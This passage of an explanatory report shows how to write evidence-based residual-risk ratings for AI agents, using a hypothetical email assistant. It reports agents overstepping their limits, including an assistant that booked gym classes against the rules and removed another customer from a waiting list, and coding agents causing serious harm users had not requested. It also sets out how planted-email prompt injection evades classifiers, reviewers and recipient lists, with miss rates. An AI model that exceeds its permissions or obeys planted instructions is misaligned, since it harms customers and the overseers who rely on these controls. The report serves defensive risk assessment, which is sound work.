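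### Failure rates in real use

A few organisations have published figures from agents in operation. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports on OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. Anthropic examined customers' coding sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* summarises survey results from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for agents.

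| Record | Result | Denominator | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, to October 2025 | 1,200 incidents | Unknown | Contains only what people reported |
| OpenAI's internal coding agents, five months | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the highest level | Tens of millions of runs | Many alerts came from deliberate attacks by OpenAI's own testers, and unflagged failures are missing |
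| Anthropic's coding agent, May to June 2026 | Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with the classifier | Sessions already flagged | Only accounts that had agreed to share data |
| AIUC-1 briefing, survey of organisations | 80% reported risky agent behaviour | Organisations | One episode counts the same as hundreds |

OpenAI's record has the best denominator, "tens of millions" of runs. If that means 20 million, there was one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, though the rate of failures could be higher or lower than the rate of alerts. OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is useful evidence about how often the monitor misses failures, but its strength depends on how many interactions employees reported. If there were ten, the monitor could still be missing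 up to 26% of such cases. Employees probably notice the same conspicuous failures that a monitor flags, and the comparison leaves out any failures that both miss.

Anthropic's two percentages suggest that its classifier works better than manual approval, but we can't calculate a failure rate for either because Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 1 in 300 automatic ones. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 8 per 100,000 automatic ones, so the classifier would do worse than manual approval.

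The survey figure is even weaker evidence of likelihood per task. According to the same briefing, only 21% of executives had complete visibility into what their agents could access and do, so many respondents may not have known what their agents were doing.

These records don't show whether one approach to governing agents prevents more incidents than another, either. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates between organisations that use technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. He called the field of agent security "too nascent for that kind of controlled comparison". Koyejo favours technically specific controls and co-founded a company, Virtue AI, that has published a case study on applying them, so he had good reason to cite such a study if one existed.

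### What insurers know

Insurers mostly do not have better data on agents yet, although they might be expected to because they pay for losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe incident data as scarce but growing quickly, and expect tables of loss frequency to come later. Several contributors work for insurers or brokers, and Trout's employer underwrites AI risk, so they have a commercial interest in the market but also direct knowledge of what it lacks.

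The cost of an incident is easier to estimate than its frequency. A leak of customer records costs about the same whether an employee or an agent caused it, so insurers can estimate the cost from decades of ordinary claims. The assistant's owner can do the same when rating impact.

Trout and colleagues propose using simulated tests of each system, instead of loss records, to estimate how often losses occur. They argue that tests suit agents better because two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates and because loss data goes out of date within months. Tests are a reasonable basis for setting a price, but an insurer's price set this way is not independent evidence of likelihood. An owner who cites a cheap policy as proof of low likelihood may be counting the company's own test results twice.

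Agent failures can also go unnoticed. An assistant that sends a customer the wrong file doesn't crash, and the customer may never mention the mistake. Trout and colleagues want agents to have software that detects anomalies, and doubt that companies will report near misses that could hurt their reputation unless governments require it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what information developers and deployers should keep for investigators.

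More than 120 organisations have proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Axios' *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework*. Members would have to disclose certain agent incidents, including data breaches and unauthorised access. That would improve the count of incidents, but calculating an incident rate would also require members to report how many tasks their agents had handled.

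### When the system changes

A year of service without a disclosure would support an upper bound of three disclosures a year, provided the company would have noticed any. If the company changed the assistant's model after ten months, only the 20,000 tasks from the last two months are evidence about the current system, and they support an upper bound of 18 disclosures a year.

Some changes invalidate more of the operating record than others. A new model can change every rate. Rewording the outgoing reviewer's prompt changes its miss rate but not the incoming classifier's. If the assistant gains a web browser, it will read text from sources that the old record doesn't cover. If it gains access to payment details, a mistake that used to be harmless may disclose them. The evidence that the recipient list blocks unlisted addresses remains valid after all of these changes, as long as nobody edits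 the list or gives the assistant another way to send data.

Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a fix can introduce new faults also applies to classifiers. Anthropic strengthened its classifier after the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns that neither the attacks nor the 7% represent real traffic.

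Frequent changes to an agent limit how low a likelihood rating its operating record can support. Trout and colleagues estimate that agents go through a cycle of development, use and learning in about eight months, compared with ten years for cars. In eight months the assistant handles 80,000 tasks. If none ends in a disclosure, the upper bound on disclosures is 4.5 a year, which is moderate on NIST's frequency scale. A "low" rating would need three years without a disclosure, and the system would go through about four versions in that time. A vendor could collect enough evidence sooner by pooling records from many customers with the same configuration.

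The paired comparison described earlier for attacks also works on archived emails, and it lets the owner keep using some old evidence. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password manager company 1Password, told Help Net Security that any model update, prompt change or reconfiguration should automatically trigger a set of attack tests, and that people should investigate meaningful differences.

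Monitoring can reveal changes in common events much sooner than changes in rare ones. Suppose the reviewer normally blocks 200 messages a month, most of them harmless. If an update doubles that rate, the company will see about 93 blocks in a week instead of 47 and can investigate. But if the update increases disclosures from one a year to five, there is an even chance that none will occur in the first seven weeks. By monitoring blocks, tool calls and message lengths, the company can detect that the assistant behaves differently, but it still has to test whether the assistant has become more dangerous.

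Gradual change is easier to overlook. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from safety engineering to a generic coding agent at an AI laboratory. It concludes that routine variation in operations can slowly make safeguards less well calibrated and less independent of one another. In the assistant's case, staff might relax the classifier slightly after each complaint about blocked mail, or save money by moving the reviewer to the same model as the agent. The paper also finds that delays can make an otherwise valid intervention useless. For example, a monitor that reads messages an hour after they are sent can report a disclosure but cannot prevent it.

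### How scoring schemes assign likelihood

Most organisations will have to rate an agent before they have any useful record of how it operates. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, developed for this purpose. A team lists what its agent can do, looks up the associated risks in a register, and rates each for impact and likelihood on a five-point scale. Risks at or above the organisation's thresholds then require controls.

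One worked example, for a research agent that browses the web, starts with 38 applicable risks and ends with ten. Prompt injection through malicious websites is rated 5 out of 5 for likelihood, because real cases exist and an attacker needs no access to the system. In another example, the likelihood of a coding agent deleting databases is rated 4 out of 5. Khoo and colleagues cite a well-known case but describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce.

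The agent's capabilities, the access an attacker would need and the existence of a precedent are observed, but the frequency is a guess. A precedent proves that something can happen, and as companies run billions of agent tasks, even a one-in-a-billion failure will have a precedent. A rating that relies on precedents will therefore drift upwards as agents spread, even if each agent becomes safer. The choice between 3 and 4 can also determine whether a risk is treated at all. The coding agent's company set its likelihood threshold at 3, but the research agent's company set it at 4, so a rating of 3 would have removed the risk from the research agent's list.

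The framework rates likelihood before controls are applied. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* advises teams to evaluate the residual risk afterwards and warns that filters trained on past attacks may not stop new ones. It recommends controls that are "actionable, composable, and measurable", but "measurable" here means that teams can check whether they have implemented a control correctly. It gives no miss rates for its sample controls, so a team cannot calculate how far a filter should lower a likelihood rating of 5.

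OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, uses a formula instead. Its scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, AIVSS-Agentic, starts from the flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an existing scale for technical severity from 0 to 10. The assessor then scores ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tool access and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1:

score = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features/10) × T] × M

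T is 1 if the flaw is under active attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration of an attack exists and 0.5 otherwise. M is 1 if controls are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

Suppose the assistant has a prompt-injection flaw with a CVSS score of 7 and a working demonstration, and its features add up to 4.5. Its OWASP score is 8.3 (high) without effective controls, 6.9 (medium) with partial controls and 5.6 (medium) with strong ones. Raising the score for unpredictable behaviour from 0.5 to 1 would add only 0.15 to the result before controls. The label for the controls affects the result far more, but it is the input least supported by measurement. OWASP requires validation for the "strong" label but sets no miss rate, and it describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong controls as a provisional value that its designers agreed on and expect to calibrate later.

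An assessor can observe the permissions, the memory settings and any published exploit, but the weights and the effect of the controls are judgements. The number of attacks is not an input, so a company that receives two planted emails a year gets the same score as one that receives 240. The factor of 0.67 also means that any flaw with strong controls scores at most 6.7, and that even a limit that closes the path completely cannot lower a score by more than a third. OWASP warns users not to average the scores or read meaning into decimals within a severity band. These sensible warnings also rule out converting a score into a probability.

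FAIR multiplies the frequency of loss events by their cost, so analysts must supply the missing quantities. In the FAIR Institute's vendor-email example, only the number of scans is a known setting, while the failure rate and the cost per incident are assumptions. The institute suggests estimating the frequency of attacks from a company's open vulnerabilities and industry threat intelligence, and the strength of the company's defences from the controls in a published framework. Both estimates use observable information, but converting it into a rate still requires a guess.

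Even a count from the company's own logs needs such a guess, because the logs don't show how many planted emails the classifier missed. If it catches 216 a year, the total is 240 if it misses 10% and 360 if it misses 40%. FAIR still has an advantage over the other two schemes because it produces a forecast that can be checked against events. Eight disclosures in a year would be strong evidence against an estimate of 1.2. A score of 6.9 doesn't predict a number of disclosures, so no count could contradict it.

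### How far to trust an expert's number

Nuclear power offers one of the few tests of expert estimates made before much data existed. Trout and colleagues recount that early insurers put serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time put them at one in 20,000. A fleet of 100 reactors would average one accident every four years at the insurers' rate and one every 200 years at the government's. A later study found that the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude. Having money at stake may have helped the insurers, but one success that people remember decades later cannot establish that insurers are generally good at estimating risks with little data.

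There is some reason to doubt underwriters' instincts about agents. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the insurance market Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so the gap is at most weak evidence that underwriters are too optimistic.

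A single expert's estimate also doesn't show how much other experts would disagree. Suppose five experts estimate the assistant's disclosures at 0.02, 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 20 a year. The median is 0.5, which is low on NIST's frequency scale, but the mean is 4.5, which is moderate. The rating would then depend on which average the analyst used, and few managers would think to ask. Mengesha and colleagues have a stricter rule for their incident estimates. The analyst should decline to give an estimate if the experts cannot reach a consensus or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and these five estimates span a factor of 1,000.

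Structured elicitation tries to reduce such differences by having experts estimate separately, compare their reasons and then revise. Test or benchmark results give them a shared starting point, but only for what the test measured. Two experts may both accept that attackers succeeded in 12 of 200 test attempts, or 6%, but if one expects 24 comparable attacks a year and the other 2,400, they will predict 1.4 and 144 disclosures a year. An assessor should therefore ask separately about the number of attacks, the attackers' skill and the success rate, and record the range for each. If the estimates converge after discussion without any new data, the experts may have deferred to the most confident person.

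The company can also test each expert by asking for 90% ranges on 20 quantities it can look up, such as the number of messages blocked last month or the share of emails with attachments. A well-calibrated expert has about a 96% chance of giving at least 16 ranges that contain the answer. An expert whose ranges contain the answer only 60% of the time has about a 5% chance. Reaching 16 shows that the expert judges their own uncertainty realistically on everyday quantities, but it is weaker evidence about their judgement of an event they have never seen.

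### Consistent scores and correct scores

Because experts disagree so widely, a scheme that scores observable features is appealing. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is separate from GovTech's framework of the same abbreviation, places an agent in one of three tiers on each of twelve dimensions. For system reach, an agent confined to one internal system is in the lowest tier and one that reaches third-party systems is in the highest. Two assessors with the same list of permissions should choose the same tier, and can do so before the agent has run. If somebody widens the permissions, assessors can change the score the same day, long before the effect would appear in an incident record. Khoo and colleagues likewise list a degree of consistency across systems as a benefit of their framework.

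Assessors can agree on a wrong rating. Two companies might give their agents identical permissions, but one company's reviewer misses 3% of harmful messages and the other's misses 30%. A scheme based only on permissions would give both companies' agents the same rating every time. Consistency can even make the errors worse for a large organisation. If a scheme underrates the risk from email agents, a company with 50 of them will have 50 ratings that are too low. With 50 independent assessors, some errors would cancel out, and the manager could at least see from their disagreement that the ratings were uncertain.

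The objection rules out using feature scores as likelihoods, but assessors can still use them to decide which agents to test first, because that only requires ranking agents roughly correctly. Whatever the exact rates, an agent that reads outside email, holds customer records and can send messages has more ways to cause a disclosure than one that only summarises internal documents.

Researchers would need far less data to check the ranking than to establish a low failure rate. If high-scoring agents average two incidents a year and low-scoring ones average one, following 20 of each for a year should produce about 40 incidents against 20, and chance would rarely cause a gap that large. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.1, the same comparison takes 200 of each, which is more than most companies have, but an insurer or an industry exchange could easily gather data on that many. Khoo and colleagues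 leave empirical validation of their risks and controls to future work, and OWASP is waiting for organisations to report how well their mitigations perform.

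## Writing a residual-risk statement that the evidence supports

The owner of a new agent usually has to rate its risk before good likelihood data exists. Impact is easier to rate because it depends mainly on the agent's permissions, which the owner can look up in the configuration.

### Impact from permissions

Suppose the company's database holds 50,000 customer files and the email assistant can open any of them. If the assistant made a mistake, it would usually send one customer's file to one wrong person. An attacker who controlled it through prompt injection could ask for all 50,000, so error and prompt injection need separate impact ratings.

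In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the owner should plan for the attacker. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent it by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it is given, whoever wrote that text.

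David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that security teams should manage it as a residual risk. If an agent can use tools, teams should judge the impact by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use of a language model.

To apply this test to the assistant, the owner can imagine giving an attacker the database login and the mailbox. The attacker could export every file and could also send customers false invoices from the company's address, which is a different event and needs its own rating. The company can easily limit some of this harm. If the database limits each task to five files, one successful email exposes at most five customers, although the attacker can send it again. Suppose the company sets that limit and then rates the impact of a disclosure as moderate,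 whether it comes from an error or an attack.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies similarly hold in their joint guidance that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. One example they give of overly broad access is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise links the risk from agents to their elevated credentials and ability to act at scale. The joint guidance also advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The assistant can't take back an email it has sent, so sending mail needs stricter limits than drafting it.

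An agent can cause irreversible harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

### Three ways to rate likelihood on thin evidence

One option is to rate the agent at the upper bound of its failure rate. After 300 clean runs, the assistant's failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,200 disclosures a year, so its likelihood rating would be very high. Anyone can check the calculation, and the owner can improve the rating only by collecting more evidence. But the rating then depends more on the testing budget than on the agent. A company with 100 new agents and 300 clean runs for each would rate them all the same, so the ratings wouldn't help it decide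 which to fix first. The bound also doesn't cover attacks that the testers didn't try.

Another option is to assume that the event will happen and rate the agent by impact alone. The joint guidance partly supports this, advising organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods and standards mature, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The owner then needs no miss rates, and the rating doesn't change when attackers find a new method. This approach also encourages designers to set limits such as the one on customer files. The main objection is that the rating ignores how much controls reduce the likelihood of the event. An assistant with a good outgoing reviewer gets the same rating as one with no reviewer, so a manager who relies on the rating has no reason to pay for a reviewer.

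The owner can also choose an ordinal level and add a separate confidence label, such as "low, with low confidence". This is quick, and it would distinguish operator A, who knew the failure rate from long experience, from operator B, who was unsure whether the controls had a flaw. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method, which records whether each fact about an agent was measured, read from the configuration, taken from a document or simply vouched for.

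It is hard to know how a confidence label should change a decision. A manager can't tell whether "low, with low confidence" is better or worse than "moderate, with high confidence", and the label is easily lost when somebody copies only the rating into a risk register. Stating confidence as a number can mislead too. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on recording doubts in safety arguments, warns that people can manipulate such figures to create an illusion of rigour.

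The upper bound is the best choice for the assistant's own errors, because the company can cheaply test tens of thousands of ordinary emails. For prompt injection, the owner should set permissions on the assumption that an attack will succeed, but still needs a likelihood to decide whether the classifier and the reviewer are worth their cost. A range is more useful for that decision than a confidence label. If the estimate is 0.3 disclosures a year but the true figure could be 3, the manager can work out what a wrong estimate would cost.

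### The parts of a statement

A defensible statement has eight parts:

- The event, defined so clearly that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
- The period, with the expected number of tasks.
- The operating conditions, including the model version, tools, permissions and control settings.
- The evidence, including how many different inputs the team tested and how it detected failures.
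- The estimate and its range.
- The assumptions that the evidence does not test.
- The owner, a named person who can accept the risk or switch the agent off.
- The conditions for review, which are an expiry date and a list of changes that invalidate the estimate.

Most of these parts have a counterpart in the Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues circulated as a working draft in September 2026. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. The claim in a profile is only that one deployed agent works reliably within a scope of (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is the agent's level of autonomy, O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it.

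The email assistant would probably be at T4, the highest level, because it sends mail without prior approval. O would be customer correspondence. A⁺ would include reading records and sending external messages, which Hsu and colleagues class as hard to reverse, and A⁻ might include changing records or granting access. If the assistant's settings required human approval but the logs showed people approving everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify it by what people did.

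A profile also lists an accountable owner and the changes that void it. One worked example covers a coding agent that may run tests and propose changes but may not merge or deploy them. The claim lapses after a month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change materially. This rule is sensible, but it limits how much evidence the assistant's own operating record could provide before the profile expires. A month of 10,000 tasks without a disclosure gives an upper bound equivalent to 36 disclosures a year, which is high on NIST's frequency scale.

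The profile does not include a likelihood. Its safety requirements, called floors, are pass-or-fail conditions such as "no attempted catastrophic action during the run". An agent could meet that floor in 30 runs or in 30,000, and the upper bounds on the probability of such an attempt would differ by a factor of almost a thousand. Hsu and colleagues want the test plan to fix the number of runs, but they leave open how many are needed when behaviour varies or errors are serious. Their test scenarios include hidden instructions, but they exclude cybersecurity adequacy from the profile's scope, so a bank could not use a profile in place of a rating for prompt injection.

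Their rule for mixed evidence would also help in a residual-risk statement. If an independent assessor has tested the controls but the bank has only described the agent's autonomy, the headline level of assurance is the lower of the two levels that this evidence supports. An owner who has carefully measured the reviewer's performance but guessed the number of attacks should present the resulting likelihood as partly a guess.

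### Rating the assistant's errors

To rate disclosures that involve no attacker, the company replays 40,000 different emails from its archive. It replaces the real customers with invented ones and switches on the classifier and the reviewer, but not yet the recipient list. At the speed and cost assumed earlier, this takes under seven hours and costs $4,000. A program searches the outgoing mail for the invented customers' codes and finds no disclosures.

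The 95% upper bound is then about nine disclosures a year. To check the program, the team plants 29 disclosures, and the program finds them all. Allowing for disclosures that the program might still miss raises the bound to just under ten a year, at 90% confidence.

Ten disclosures a year is the top of the moderate level on NIST's frequency scale, so the evidence supports a rating of "moderate or lower". At that rate, the likelihood of at least one disclosure in a year is over 99.9%, which an assessor using the score column would rate as very high. Supporting a rating of low would take more than 360,000 clean runs. These would cost only about $36,000, but they would require three years' worth of mail, and the archive may not contain that many different emails.

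### Rating prompt injection

Suppose the company expects 12 emails a year containing planted instructions that the assistant would follow if nothing stopped it. This number comes from the classifier's log and the security team's judgement, so it is much less certain than the test results. In the earlier example of easy and hard attacks, multiplying the two controls' miss rates gave a joint miss rate of 0.35%, while allowing for attacks that both find hard gave 2.5%. The likelihood of at least one disclosure in a year is then:

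1 − (1 − 0.0035)^12 = 4% if the misses are independent

1 − (1 − 0.025)^12 = 26% if both controls find the same attacks hard

NIST gives yearly frequencies only for errors and accidents, so the assessor has to use the score column for attacks. If the scores are read as percentages, 4% is very low and 26% is moderate. An assessor who wrongly assumed independence would lower the likelihood rating by two levels without making the assistant any safer.

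NIST's sample matrix would give a low overall likelihood in both cases. With 12 attacks expected, the likelihood of initiation is very high. The chance that a single attack causes harm is very low on the scale, whether it is 0.35% or 2.5%. An assessor who has to use the matrix should report the yearly percentages beside the level.

### What the recipient list changes

The company now turns on the recipient list. In the joint test described earlier, ten of 400 attacks got past both the classifier and the reviewer. Suppose 80 of the 400 told the assistant to write to a listed customer's address, and four of the ten that got through were among those 80. The list blocks the other six, so the joint miss rate falls from 2.5% to 1%, and the yearly likelihood falls from 26% to 11%, which is low.

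That result holds only if attackers keep using the same mix of addresses. If they all register as customers, the relevant miss rate is four in 80, or 5%, and the likelihood is 46%. The likelihood is higher than it was without the list because the reviewer misses a larger share of the messages to real customers. Attackers could have used customer accounts before the list was introduced, but they had no reason to. The likelihood also depends on the number of attacks, as the table shows.

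| Controls and joint miss rate | 4 attacks a year | 12 attacks a year | 36 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and reviewer, assuming independence (0.35%) | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Classifier and reviewer, tested together (2.5%) | 10% | 26% | 60% |
| With the list, same mix of addresses (1%) | 4% | 11% | 30% |
| With the list, all attackers using customer accounts (5%) | 19% | 46% | 84% |

Adding the list could therefore leave the rating at moderate, but it changes the evidence needed to support that rating. For unlisted addresses, the company no longer needs a miss rate and only has to check that the list is correct and that the assistant has no other way to send mail. The testers should next write more attacks that use customer accounts, because four misses in 80 attacks are compatible with a miss rate as high as 11%, which would make the yearly likelihood 76%.

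The bound on the assistant's errors stays at just under ten a year, because it is calculated from the number of clean runs and the list can only remove disclosures that the team never observed.

A stricter limit would prevent both events. David C recounts a rule that emerged from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The database limit suggested earlier follows this rule because it returns only the records of the customer being answered. If the company identifies senders correctly, and the assistant replies only to them and keeps no records between tasks, the limit prevents errors as well as attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts least-privilege access among the established deterministic controls that companies deploying agents can use.

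### Connecting the claim to its evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument for a claim. Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until they can point to evidence for each. They also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For the assistant, the main claim could be that prompt injection has no more than a 50% chance of causing a disclosure in the next year. It would rest on these four claims:

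| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 attacks a year would work without the controls | Classifier log and the security team's estimate | The log omits attacks that the classifier missed, and somebody could publish a working attack |
| The classifier and the reviewer together miss at most 5% of attacks that use customer accounts | Joint test | Only 80 test attacks used such accounts, and one team wrote them all |
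| The list blocks every other address | Inspection and attempts to send to forbidden addresses | An employee could add a wildcard |
| The company is using the versions it tested | Version log | The vendor could change a model without notice |

If the four claims are true, the likelihood is at most 46%. A manager who doubts the result can say which claim is weak and what evidence would settle it. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the rationale for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. This matters most when somebody dismisses a doubt. For example, the owner might stop worrying that only one team did the testing because an outside firm also found no new attacks. If the record shows that the firm had only two days, a later reviewer can reopen the question.

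*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for an advanced AI system with a top-level target of 1 in 10,000. Its table of defeaters lists the target's lack of a derivation or confidence assessment as an open problem. Another entry notes that two claims in the case depend on the same evaluation method instead of independent evaluations. The assistant's owner could make the same mistake by citing the classifier's and the reviewer's miss rates as independent evidence when both came from one set of attacks. If those attacks were unrealistic, both figures would be wrong.

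Assurance cases traditionally assume that the system and the evidence stay fairly stable and that people manage the changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that agents undermine all these assumptions, and that their assurance cases should track changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that invalidate the argument. The assistant's owner can do this by linking each condition for review to a claim. For example, if the security team finds 20 planted emails in a month, it must revise the number of attacks but can keep the measured miss rates.

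### The completed statement

The weak statement in this table is typical of those in risk registers. The other statement gives the results for the assistant with all three controls on.

| Part | Weak statement | Statement that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The AI assistant leaks data | Customer records reach an unauthorised recipient through (a) the assistant's own error or (b) planted instructions |
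| Period | None | January to December 2027, about 120,000 tasks |
| Operating conditions | Controls are in place | The assistant reads incoming mail, opens up to five customer files per task and sends mail without approval. The classifier, the reviewer and the recipient list are on. The attached record gives all versions, prompts and thresholds |
| Evidence | None | (a) 40,000 different archived emails produced no detected disclosures, and the detector found all 29 planted ones. (b) Of 400 attacks that the assistant followed, ten got past the classifier and the reviewer, and four of those used listed addresses |
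| Likelihood | Low | (a) At most ten disclosures a year, with 90% confidence: moderate or lower by frequency. (b) 11% a year if attackers use the same mix of addresses as the testers, 46% if all use customer accounts, with a range of 4% to 76% for test error: moderate by score |
| Impact | Moderate | Moderate. An error usually exposes one customer, and a successful attack exposes up to five per email |
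| Assumptions | None | Next year's mail resembles the archive. Twelve effective attacks arrive, no better than the testers' own. The list contains no wildcard. The assistant carries nothing over between tasks |
| Owner | None | The head of customer service, who can switch the assistant off |
| Review | Yearly | On 31 December 2027, or after a disclosure, a change to a model, prompt, tool or permission, or more than three effective attacks in a month |

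The 4% to 76% range for attacks combines uncertainty in the test results with uncertainty about which addresses attackers will use. It still assumes 12 attacks a year, so the owner should revisit it if attacks become more frequent.

The company can check the longer statement against later incidents, which it could not do with the single word "low". If errors caused 16 disclosures in a year, the bound of ten would be hard to defend, because the chance of 16 or more would be less than 5% at a true rate of ten. Three successful attacks would also cast doubt on the estimate for prompt injection, even if every attacker used a customer account.

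A manager who won't accept up to a 46% chance of losing five customers' files can also see from the longer statement that most of the remaining risk comes from the assistant's access to other customers' records. Restricting that access would probably reduce the risk more than buying another classifier. If the assistant can't do its job under that restriction, this may be the kind of system for which David C thinks a language model is a poor choice.

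### Legal requirements and standards

The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the EU AI Act's risk-management rule for high-risk systems, as amended in July 2026. Providers must take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify an acceptable level. They must first try to remove or reduce a risk through design, then add controls for what they can't eliminate. They must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. For example, a provider that set a threshold of one disclosure in 12,000 tasks at 95% confidence would know before testing that it needed 36,000 runs without a disclosure.

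These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since the summer, amended the Act and postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An assistant that answers ordinary customer mail would probably not count as high-risk, although one that helped decide who gets an essential service might. The rule also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's own financial losses.

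CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard intended to support the Act, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels either. It has separate clauses on evaluating residual risk and overall residual risk. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, was open for public comment until 11 November 2026.

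*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" through proportionality and the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. On that reading, to defend a 46% likelihood, the provider of a high-risk assistant would have to disclose it and also explain why restricting the database was impracticable.

In the United States, NIST is preparing control overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular technologies. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes one planned overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both as proposed use cases. The project took this name the same month because an executive order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial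 intelligence" with "super intelligence". Only the overlay for predictive AI has a published outline. An overlay can select controls, modify them and fix some of their settings, but NIST's descriptions of the agent overlays contain no miss rates or acceptable levels of residual risk.

Hsu and colleagues report that the US federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, and directs banks to their broader risk-management practices. In Britain, the NCSC is still developing formal guidance on agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Its interim advice from August 2026 is to assess, before deploying a system, how much autonomy it needs and what could go wrong, and not to rely solely on the model's built-in safeguards.
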